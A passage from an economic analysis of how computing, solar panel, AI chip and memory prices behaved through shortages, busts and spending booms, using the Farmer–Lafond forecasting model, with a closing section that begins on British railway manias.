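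The longer averages don't help much. Nordhaus finds slower growth from 1995 to 2006 than in the decade before, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the later period includes the boom as well as the bust.

Chipmakers cut their spending on factories and equipment steeply after 2000, and again in 2008 and 2009. Neither Nordhaus nor later work in the same tradition matches yearly prices to that investment, so these studies don't show how much a given spending cut slowed progress. The dates of new generations of manufacturing technology, called nodes, are a rough substitute. New nodes kept arriving about every two years through both downturns. Companies apparently protected the next generation while cutting back on capacity for the current one, which would make sense because a company that skips a generation can lose its market when demand returns.

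### A recession inside a ten-year average

The effect of the 2008–2009 recession is even harder to isolate. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard performance tests and retail processor prices. It estimates one average rate for each of three periods, with breaks in 2005, around when clock speeds stopped rising, and in 2015, chosen to keep the periods roughly equal. The whole recession is therefore averaged into the rate for 2005 to 2015.

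Other series have shorter intervals but measure something narrower. The official American price index for microprocessors fell faster in the four years that included the recession than in the years just after, though Intel's margins also affected it.

Muehlhauser and Rieber found that the cost of hard drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, through both busts, until floods in Thailand damaged several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat. Blok's *Trends in Computing (2011)*, which uses monthly prices from Canadian shops, dates the interruption to the same floods. Blok also noticed a sharp disturbance in memory prices at the end of 2001 but attributed it to price fixing. Storage is not computation, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that losing factories can interrupt a price trend that two busts did not.

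### A slowdown that doesn't match the busts

The largest change Coyle and Hampton find is a long slowdown in the decline of computing costs. The average cost of computation on ordinary processors fell 36 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 percent from 2005 to 2015 and 3 percent from 2015 to 2022. (Their tables show smaller numbers because they use base-10 logarithms.) On one of their four performance tests, the cost rose about 15 percent a year after 2015. Their summary dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but the annual rate of decline they estimate for processors had already fallen by about half after 2005.

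Graphics chips, which most AI developers came to use, did better. Their computation per dollar grew 1.39-fold a year from 2006 to 2015 and 1.21-fold a year afterward. The later rate is below the 1.4-fold annual growth that forecasters often assume for AI hardware, but it is for graphics chips in general and predates the current boom in AI spending.

Processor costs fell fastest in the period that contained the dot-com bust and slowest in a period of mostly economic growth, so the timing does not support a simple link between busts and slower progress. Pandemic shortages may have made the last years of the slowdown worse, but it began before them. Physical limits and the rising cost of each new manufacturing node are more likely causes.

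A delayed effect is possible, however. Designing a chip and preparing a factory take years, so the computers on sale in 2002 mostly reflected decisions made during the boom. Research canceled in 2009 might likewise have held back products in 2013 or later. Intel's schedule did slip after 2014, but Intel had many other difficulties by then, and none of these studies can separate their effects from any effect of canceled research.

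### What survived each bust

The table shows yearly growth in computation per dollar around each downturn. Each row uses a different set of machines, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Downturn | Before | Nearest available period | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1933 | about 1.0-fold | too few machines | about 1.0-fold until the war |
| 2000–2003 | 2.0-fold (1998–2000) | 1.5-fold (2000–2002) | no yearly figures |
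| 2008–2009 | 1.57-fold (2000–2005) | 1.23-fold (2005–2015) | 1.03-fold (2015–2022) |

During the Depression, the price of computing had no trend, in direction or rate, established well enough to say it survived. Computing kept getting cheaper through the dot-com bust, though perhaps more slowly for a couple of years. It also kept getting cheaper through the 2008 recession, but the rate of decline was already slowing and never recovered on ordinary processors. Jurvetson is therefore right about the direction since the 1940s, but the claim that the economy doesn't affect the pace goes well beyond the data.

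For a forecast of AI compute, how fast the price of computation falls matters far more than whether it falls. At the three processor rates in the last row, a dollar would buy about 90 times, 8 times or 1.4 times as much computation after ten years. Both modern busts were also short. Chipmakers could keep developing new technology through two bad years because they expected sales to recover, and sales did. If AI spending leveled off for a decade, they would have no such recovery to expect, and the record of computing since 1945 includes no comparable period.

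## Solar panel costs through a shortage and a bust

Spending on solar panels stopped growing for a decade. Yearly prices for solar panels, or modules, go back to 1975 and are given in dollars per watt of capacity (the power a panel gives in full sunlight). Buyers kept records through a boom, a severe shortage of the main raw material and a bust that ruined well-known manufacturers.

### Decades of decline

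A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). By 2013 it cost $0.82, about 1/2,330 as much. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) gives yearly prices in constant 2021 dollars, starting at $115 in 1975. The price fell 23 percent a year to $32 in 1980, then 8 percent a year to $4.11 in 2004. A later collapse brought the average decline from 1980 to 2013 to about 10 percent a year.

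Few people in the industry expected prices to fall so far. In the early 1980s, when panels cost around $10 a watt, some experts calculated that silicon cells could not get much cheaper than $1 a watt, according to TaiyangNews' *Price Trends Since The Early Solar Years*. Chinese panels now sell for about a ninth of that $1, even before adjusting for inflation.

### The silicon shortage

In 2004, Germany greatly increased its subsidies for solar power. Demand surged, and producers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells, could not keep up. The price of polysilicon rose from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008, according to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008). *Solar power gets a break* (Leonard, 2009) reports a peak of around $450 on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery. Most panel makers bought under contract and paid less.

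Panel prices stopped falling and rose 11 percent from 2004 to 2007, to $4.56. In 2008 they were still slightly higher than in 2004, although the world's installed solar capacity had grown almost fivefold. *Are recent declines in solar PV module prices sustainable?* cites a long-run learning curve in which prices fall by close to 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, prices should have dropped 40 percent from 2004 to 2008.

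Silicon prices shaped what engineers worked on during the shortage. The chief technology officer of manufacturer REC told Recharge that cell efficiency grew slowly in those years because everyone was trying to raise volume and cut thinner wafers from the same silicon.

### Collapse and bankruptcies

Module prices began to drop sharply in the last quarter of 2008, as the financial crisis spread. Silicon costs fell more slowly at first, which squeezed manufacturers' margins, according to Inside Climate News' *Polysilicon Price Plunge Provides a Ray of Hope for Solar Industry*. New silicon plants then opened and Chinese companies expanded rapidly. In Gapminder's data, the price fell from $4.15 in 2008 to $1.77 in 2011 and $0.73 in 2013, an average of 29 percent a year.

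Part of that fall may come from a break in the data. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), a later version of the same series, notes that the figures from 2010 onward are European benchmark prices, at first for a cheaper type of panel. But American prices fell almost as much. The US Energy Information Administration's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22* shows a drop from $3.49 in 2008 to $0.75 in 2013, not adjusted for inflation.

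Solyndra, a California manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in September 2011. Its panels did not use polysilicon, which had looked like an advantage when polysilicon was expensive. The main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, which had recently been the world's largest panel maker, entered bankruptcy in March 2013. Between 2011 and 2013, the average American panel price fell by another 53 percent.

Lost margins and the end of scarce silicon could explain about half of the price collapse between 2008 and 2013 on a log scale, and the rest of the cost was still falling at least as fast as the long-run trend. If manufacturers kept 40 percent of the price as gross margin in 2008 and sold at cost by 2013, removing the margin takes the 2008 price from $4.15 to $2.49 a watt. MIT Technology Review (2008) put silicon at up to a third of the cost of a panel. Even if that entire third disappeared, a panel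 would still have cost $1.66 a watt. Falling from there to $0.73 in 2013 is a decline of 15 percent a year, or 11 percent if manufacturers were selling at 20 percent below cost in 2013.

*Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics* (Pillai, 2015) examined the production costs of 15 manufacturers from 2005 to 2012. Neither learning from experience nor larger scale had a significant effect on costs once the analysis included cheaper silicon, the growing presence of Chinese manufacturers, better technology and higher investment across the industry. Chinese companies' costs were 22.4 percent lower than other companies' costs. The effect of investment suggests that the boom paid for some of the cost reductions that arrived during the bust.

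### Ten years without growth in spending

Multiplying each year's price by the capacity added gives a rough estimate of what the world spent on panels. The table uses Gapminder's figures, in 2021 dollars.

| Year | Price per watt | Capacity added (gigawatts) | Spending on panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $4.11 | 0.8 | $3 billion |
| 2008 | $4.15 | 6.2 | $26 billion |
| 2011 | $1.77 | 31.9 | $56 billion |
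| 2013 | $0.73 | 34.9 | $26 billion |
| 2017 | $0.49 | 94.8 | $46 billion |
| 2021 | $0.27 | 141.2 | $38 billion |

Spending on solar panels grew about 1.5-fold a year from 2004 to 2011, a little more slowly than the hyperscalers' capex has grown recently. It then fell by more than half in two years, and in 2021 it was still a third below its peak. But prices fell 12 percent a year from 2013 to 2021, faster than they had from 1980 to 2004.

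This is the best evidence so far for the hypothesis that unit costs keep falling after spending stops growing, but it does not transfer directly to AI because governments created much of the demand for solar power and kept supporting it through the bust. *A Model of Competition in the Solar Panel Industry* (Pillai and McLaughlin, 2013) describes demand as essentially driven by government policy. Several European countries required utilities to buy solar electricity at a guaranteed price, a guarantee no government has given for the output of AI models. Pillai cites an estimate that German subsidies from 2000 to 2010 cost over 53 billion euros. Panel makers could therefore count on selling more watts each year, even at a loss.

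The bust may also have done damage that doesn't appear in price data. ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute, argues that subsidized Chinese competition drove many innovative manufacturers out of business, and that patenting and research spending relative to sales dropped steeply. It accepts that Chinese companies improved the manufacturing process and made the dominant type of panel much cheaper. Nobody knows whether one of the abandoned designs would have been better than that type.

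### Returning to a line or resuming a slope

After a shortage or a bust, a forecaster has to decide whether the price will return to its old trend line or continue at the old rate from wherever it now stands. Farmer and Lafond's model assumes the latter. If *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, then

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *μ*, the drift, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The noise *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts from the previous year's actual cost, so every shock carries over into all later years.

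The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) + *μt* + *e*(*t*)

In this model, the shock *e*(*t*) affects only one year. Next year's cost depends on the line, wherever this year's cost happened to be.

To see the difference, suppose a cost starts at 100 and falls 10 percent a year, and in year 3 a shortage raises it by 50 percent.

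| Year | No shock | Fixed line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 73 | 109 | 109 |
| 4 | 66 | 66 | 98 |
| 5 | 59 | 59 | 89 |
| 10 | 35 | 35 | 52 |

With a fixed line, the shortage has no effect on the cost after a year. In the random walk, the cost resumes its 10 percent yearly decline but stays 50 percent above its old path unless a later shock pushes it down. The shortage has delayed progress by almost four years, so the cost in year 7 is about what it would have been in year 3.

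Solar panel prices returned almost to their earlier trend after a silicon shortage, then fell far below it and stayed there. Extending the 1980–2004 trend gives a price of $2.92 in 2008, when the shortage had pushed the actual price 42 percent higher. By 2009 the gap had shrunk to 4 percent. The price was 61 percent below the trend by 2013 and 72 percent below it by 2021.

The two shocks may have been of different kinds. The shortage raised prices without making panels harder to manufacture, so its effect disappeared when silicon became plentiful. Much of the later fall came from cheaper production, which manufacturers had no reason to reverse. The random walk treats both changes in price as equally permanent. Memory chip prices have also risen in a shortage, which raises the same question of whether the change will last.

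### Why errors grow with the horizon

A forecast from the random walk takes the latest cost and extends the average past change. It can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year and accumulate, so after *τ* years their combined variance is *τK*². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. If the forecaster averages *m* past yearly changes, the variance of that average is *K*²/*m*, and since the mistake repeats each year, it adds *τ*²*K*²/*m* after *τ* years. The total is

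variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Farmer and Lafond estimate from 33 yearly changes in solar panel costs that *K* is 0.15. A forecast is then typically off by about 16 percent after one year and by a factor of 1.9 after 13 years. If costs always returned to a line that the forecaster knew exactly, the typical error would be about the same after 13 years as after one.

Real errors were larger than this formula implies, because shocks tend to continue in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond therefore add a parameter, *θ*, for the share of one year's shock that repeats in the next, and set it at 0.63 for all technologies. In the example above, the 50 percent increase in year 3 would lead to a further increase in year 4, leaving the cost at almost double its old path. With this change, the typical error for solar panels after 13 years is a factor of 2.4.

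### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting the years after a past date using only data from before it. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and noise from only the previous five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each forecast error by the technology's estimated noise to compare errors across volatile and stable technologies.

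The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Without *θ*, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. With *θ* at 0.63, both the size and the distribution of the errors matched the model. The sizes matched partly because *θ* was chosen to fit the errors, but a single value had to work for all 20 horizons. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic on average, though there were far fewer of them. Using more past data improved the forecasts, as one would expect if the rates of progress were fairly stable.

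Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. As a rule of thumb from the same data, *K* is 0.02 plus about three-quarters of the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. By this rule, hardware whose price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year has a *K* of about 0.28, nearly twice the value for solar panels.

A model that works on average can still fail badly for one technology. Applying the same formulas to Gapminder's prices from 1980 to 2008 gives a median forecast of $2.89 for 2013, with a 95 percent range of about $1.80 to $4.60. The actual price was $0.73. Farmer and Lafond give a higher price for 2013, about $0.95 in 2021 dollars, but even that is only about half the low end of the range. The years before 2008 included no bust, so prices had been fairly steady and *K* was only 0.07. A forecaster who has data only from a boom is likely to make the same mistake, and most of the data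 on AI chips come from a boom.

### The 2013 forecast so far

Farmer and Lafond's forecast starts from the 2013 panel price of $0.82 and assumes that the logarithm of the price falls by 0.10 a year. They gave only a 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The table compares their forecast with export prices for mainstream Chinese panels from three articles in pv magazine: *China module prices hit record lows, operating rates estimated around 60%* (2023), *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments* (2025) and *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure* (2026). The last column converts these prices to 2013 dollars, assuming that general US prices had risen 30, 36 and 40 percent by those years.

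| Date | Median forecast | 95% range | Price at the time | Price in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.29 | $0.130 | $0.10 |
| February 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05–$1.27 | $0.084 | $0.06 |
| August 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04–$1.25 | $0.108 | $0.08 |

Every price is inside its forecast range but far below the median. The model gives about an 11 percent chance of a price as low as August 2026's, and about a 5 percent chance of one as low as February 2025's. The ranges are so wide that staying inside them is a weak test. The forecast correctly predicted that prices would keep falling but underestimated how fast.

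The comparison also somewhat overstates the forecast's error, because Chinese export prices are among the lowest in the world. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that panels in Europe sold for between $0.07 and $0.25 a watt in early 2026, depending on type. But even the most expensive of these were below the median forecast after adjusting for inflation. Gapminder's series stayed much closer to the forecast through 2021. It fell 64 percent from 2013, compared with a median forecast of 55 percent.

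Recent solar panel prices are a poor guide to what panels cost to make. Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity led Chinese manufacturers to sell panels in 2025 at prices close to or below production cost. The Chinese government then intervened to limit production. The price recovered to $0.117 a watt by May 2026 but then fell again, and one analyst told pv magazine that manufacturers might have to keep selling at a loss. Policy also makes prices differ between countries. The United States planned a minimum import price of $0.38 a watt from December 4, 2026, about three and a half times the Chinese export price in August.

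Silicon had a second, shorter shortage. Its average price, in constant dollars, rose from about $11 a kilogram in 2020 to $39 in 2022, then fell below $5 by 2025. American panel prices rose 15 percent in 2022, but as after 2008, the increase did not last.

### Coal, nuclear power and the technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond removed the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, so their test is little help in predicting whether a technology will improve at all. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which ones to remove. Solar cells and nuclear power both entered practical use in the late 1950s, and nuclear power seemed at least as promising as solar. The cost of American nuclear electricity then doubled or tripled, and for decades expert forecasts were too low by about a factor of three.

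Coal is a different kind of exception. Its price has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, but after inflation it is roughly the same as in 1890. A random walk with no drift fits this record. Crude oil and gasoline also failed the test for improvement. The available records are also a biased sample, because Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long records of products that succeed.

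Chips have improved for so long that they clearly belong with solar panels rather than nuclear power. But as one component of a system gets cheaper, the others increasingly determine the total cost. Fuel, for example, makes up about 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and that cost would remain even if power plants were free. Panels and inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, now make up only about 35 percent of the cost of a large solar installation, on average across the countries Dardour and colleagues studied. Halving the price of both would lower the total by less than a fifth. By the H100 figures given earlier, the chip is about 62 percent of the cost of installed AI capacity, so halving its price would lower the total by 31 percent, unless buildings and power equipment also got cheaper.

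## AI chips and memory when a spending boom raises prices

From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year. In 2026, memory prices rose steeply, rents for several AI chips rose too, and large customers learned that AI servers would cost more in 2027. Prices rose because buyers wanted more of these products than existing factories could supply, not because the products had become harder to make.

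### Performance per dollar up to 2025

Epoch AI estimated the 49 percent from quarterly sales of 24 chips, and the estimate's 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent. It measures performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. AI models can run on less precise numbers, so newer chips often use 8-bit or 4-bit formats instead of 16-bit or 32-bit ones. Multiplying by the length keeps a chip from scoring higher only because its numbers are shorter. For example, 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers count the same as 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

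The rate is the same over a longer period. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, an increase of 49 percent a year over nine years.

Older series show slower progress. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate that computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 32 percent a year. That estimate counted only operations on 32-bit numbers, while chip designers were putting much of their effort into circuits for shorter numbers. Suppose an old chip performs 100 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and its successor, at the same price, performs 120 trillion on 32-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A 32-bit series would show a gain of 20 percent,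 while Epoch AI's measure would double. The faster rate is the better guide for AI developers because they can use the shorter formats.

Performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79 percent at the end of 2025. Because growth was uneven, the average yearly rate depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI's fitted line gives 49 percent, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent.

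The series also wouldn't show a shortage raising the price of an existing chip, because Epoch AI assigns most chips one price, from around the time each began shipping in volume. The data end in 2025, before most of the price rises.

### Why memory ran short

A chip's peak speed is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, HBM consists of stacks of DRAM beside the processor. DRAM is also the working memory of ordinary computers and phones. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

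High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52 percent of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, Epoch AI estimates. The later figure could be anywhere from 54 to 73 percent if the underlying cost estimates are all at the extremes of their ranges. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

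HBM is a much smaller share of the chip's price than of its component costs. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75 percent, so its costs are about a quarter of the price. If those costs were all components, HBM would be about 16 percent of the price. Doubling the cost of HBM would then raise the chip's price by 16 percent if Nvidia passed on only the extra dollars, or by 63 percent if it kept its percentage margin.

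HBM and ordinary DRAM start as the same kind of wafer in the same factories. A wafer used for HBM can't supply memory for phones, and it yields fewer usable bits because the connections between layers take up space and one bad layer can ruin a stack. Ordinary server memory is also in demand. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) cites TrendForce research showing that manufacturers are moving advanced production to server memory. That leaves phone makers short of memory, limits the output of new graphics memory, and may reduce the supply for PCs in 2027.

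Manufacturers can't quickly increase supply by building new plants. A memory plant usually takes at least two years, because builders must finish a dust-free hall before suppliers can install the machines, and engineers then spend months adjusting the process until most chips work.

### How far memory prices have risen

Memory prices have risen more than 400 percent since the start of 2024, to over five times their earlier level, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate reported by TechSpot (2026). The rise was steepest in 2026. TrendForce's figures, reported in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), show that DRAM contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, together multiplying the price by about 2.5.

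Many large buyers paid less than that. DRAM makers' revenue rose only 24.5 percent in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion, and long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). The shortage is therefore worst for buyers without such agreements. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), industry sources say that supply from leading manufacturers will shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects total shipments to keep growing. Both forecasts could be right if manufacturers are diverting memory from smaller customers to cloud companies.

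DRAM price increases are slowing. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026. Its quarterly forecasts for 2027, in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year. The same article gives a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. At that price, 288 gigabytes would cost $6,900 to $12,700, a quarter to a half of what an entire H100 cost in 2025.

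Prices for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, may be the first to fall. In October, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected flash prices to rise 15 to 20 percent that quarter. By late November, TrendForce considered the market oversupplied and expected prices to fall from the second quarter of 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

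### Earlier memory cycles

Memory makers have been through many shortages and gluts. Their chips are nearly interchangeable, so a small shortfall raises the price of all of them. Companies respond to the high prices by ordering new plants at the same time. Prices collapsed in 1996, 2001, 2008, 2011, 2019 and 2023, sometimes because new plants had opened and sometimes because demand had fallen. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which now make most of the world's DRAM, have good reason to expand cautiously.

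High memory prices did not last in earlier cycles, and after the mid-1990s shortage they fell even faster than Flamm considered sustainable. But the long-run decline has been much slower since then. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, cited by TechSpot, finds that memory is back at its 2007 price per unit. If prices have risen fivefold since the start of 2024, they were a fifth of the 2007 level then, which implies an average decline of only 9 percent a year over the previous 17 years. Even a tenfold rise would imply a decline of only 13 percent a year, compared with the 30 percent that Flamm found from 1974 to 1995. These estimates are rough because they combine two sources that may cover different products.

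The current shortage may also last longer than earlier ones. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year for shortages, and he expects demand to exceed supply beyond 2030. SK Hynix sells memory and benefits if customers believe this and sign long contracts, so the forecast deserves some skepticism.

### Rents for AI chips

AI chip rents have already risen and fallen once. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and passed $8 in the 2023 shortage. At the starting rent, an owner could recover the cost of a chip in under 18 months. Investors paid for many more chips, which arrived after delays, and rents fell.

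SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contracts. In this index, the H100's rental price fell 58 percent, from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025. Better chips could explain nearly all of that drop, because an older chip has to compete with newer ones on cost per operation. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the older chip's rent should fall by a third each year, or 55 percent in two years.

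That decline stopped in 2026. Contract prices for the H100 rose from $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis listed on-demand chips as sold out from February. Its composite index hardly moved through March, which shows that a price index can fail to reflect a shortage when customers can't get chips at the listed price.

H100 rental prices on the trading platform Ornn later rose 22 percent in a month, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of completed rentals, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers implied rental prices for two Blackwell chips.

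| Date | Chip | Rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | H100 | $6.62 | SemiAnalysis composite |
| First quarter of 2025 | H100 | $3.60 | SemiAnalysis composite |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.80 | SemiAnalysis composite |
| September 7, 2026 | H100 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| September 7, 2026 | B200 | $6.75 | Ornn |
| October 16, 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
| November 28, 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied price |
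| November 28, 2026 | B300 | $10.85 | Implied price |

Advertised rental prices aren't directly comparable with the prices customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, while customers paid $2.74 in completed rentals. Still, the H100 cost about as much to rent in October 2026 as it had a year earlier, although it should have become about a third cheaper over that year.

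By the end of November there were signs that the market was weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its rental price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic returned some chips. It adds that new limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad may free up more capacity. But rental prices for the H100, H200 and B200 rose in the week to November 28, so the evidence for a glut is still weak.

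Prices on long contracts hint at how fast the industry expects chips to improve. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that customers pay about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, but $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. If rents started at $40 million and fell by a third each year as chips improved, they would average $21 million over five years. The most expensive five-year contracts are slightly below that, which suggests that their signers expect chips to keep improving at about the usual pace. The comparison is rough, because companies signed these contracts at different times and owners accept less for guaranteed income.

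### Adjusting capex for higher prices

In August 2026, companies that assemble servers for customers such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle warned of price rises. Stanciuc reports that many systems with Nvidia chips will cost over 15 percent more from early 2027 because of memory costs. Amazon's cloud business had already raised its prices for AI chips by 20 percent.

When prices rise, part of the growth in capex pays for the higher prices instead of more equipment. If capex grows 60 percent in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, and equipment costs 15 percent more, the amount of equipment bought grows 39 percent (1.60/1.15 = 1.39). Better chips further increase the computing power of that equipment. The table assumes that performance per dollar would grow 49 percent a year without the price rise.

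| Price rise | Growth in equipment | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2.4-fold |
| 15%, servers only | 47% | 2.2-fold |
| 15%, everything | 39% | 2.1-fold |
| 30%, everything | 23% | 1.8-fold |

The second row is probably closest to the announced increases. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large AI data center, so a 15 percent rise in server prices adds about 9 percent to that total if nothing else changes. Performance per dollar still improves each year in every row, but a 15 percent price rise on everything reduces the yearly gain from 49 to 30 percent.

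The effect on 2026 may have been larger. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 percent of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Given the 50 percent capex growth it then expected for 2027, these shares imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by 9 percent that year. The 68 percent is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure for entire servers, and TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory sales and raised the one for capex. But if the 47 percent is right and cloud companies paid three times as much for the same memory in 2026 as in 2025, the forecast $957 billion of capex would be about $657 billion at 2025 prices. That is 41 percent more than in 2025, instead of 106 percent more. On these assumptions, the amount of equipment they bought grew more slowly than capex had in earlier years, even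 though capex itself grew faster.

### Whether prices will return to the trend

One interpretation is that engineering progress is continuing and prices will fall once manufacturers build enough capacity. A memory chip doesn't cost five times as much to make as it did in early 2024, so most of the price increase must be profit, which new supply would reduce. The silicon shortage in solar panels ended this way, and older memory shortages ended in gluts. The expected fall in flash prices also supports this view.

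The other interpretation is that unit prices keep falling only while factories can increase output as fast as demand grows. Suppose AI uses 20 percent of the world's DRAM, its demand grows 2.5-fold a year, and total output grows 20 percent a year. AI would need 42 percent of output after one year and 87 percent after two. In the third year its demand would far exceed world output, so prices would have to rise until AI companies bought less, however good the engineering was. Prices would stay high as long as spending grew quickly.

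The two interpretations are compatible, because the first is about what chips cost to make and the second is about what buyers pay during a boom. A forecast for 2027 should include the shortage, but one for the years after spending levels off can reasonably assume that factories catch up with demand, which would give buyers a one-time gain as margins shrink.

A slower decline in memory costs would be a more lasting problem. If memory is 63 percent of component costs and gets only 9 percent cheaper each year, while the other components improve at the full 49 percent, performance per dollar of components grows just 22 percent a year. This assumes that each unit of performance needs a fixed amount of memory. But performance grew faster than memory from the H200 to the GB300, so the actual slowdown is probably smaller.

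Data from 2027 and 2028 could help distinguish these cases. If memory prices fall steeply as new plants open while purchases of AI chips are still at least doubling each year, factories can keep up with the boom. If prices stay high until purchases slow, factories can't keep up. Falling prices alone would not be enough to tell, because a bust in AI spending would lower prices in either case.

The size of any fall in memory prices would also help show whether the shortage had a lasting effect. If memory had kept getting 9 percent cheaper each year since early 2024, by the end of 2028 it would cost about an eighth of its mid-2026 price. A fall of that size would return prices to their earlier trend. If prices only halved and then resumed their usual decline, the shortage would have left them permanently above that trend, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk. Memory makers' profit margins would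 show whether any remaining gap came from scarcity or from higher production costs. For AI chips, the most useful new evidence would be what buyers actually pay for the same chip in successive quarters.

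## Railway manias in Britain and the United States

The AI boom has had a sell-off but no bust, so railways better show how quickly construction spending falls after investors lose confidence. British spending on new lines grew almost ninefold from 1844 to 1847, faster than the hyperscalers' capital spending has grown, and then fell 70 percent in three years. An American railway boom ended in the panic of 1873.

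### Early profits and small deposits

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line, opened in 1830 and paid dividends of 9 to 10 percent a year from 1835. A wave of speculation followed. Railway shares fell in 1837, but the lines that companies went on to build eventually made money. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents this as a rare mania that was wildly speculative but profitable. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies investment manias, thinks this episode misled investors in the 1840s, because the 1837 crash had turned out to be premature.

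Interest rates were low after good harvests from 1842 to 1844. British government bonds paying 3 percent a year reached their face value for the first time in over a century (Campbell 2012, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*). Railways paid investors more, and their dividends were rising.

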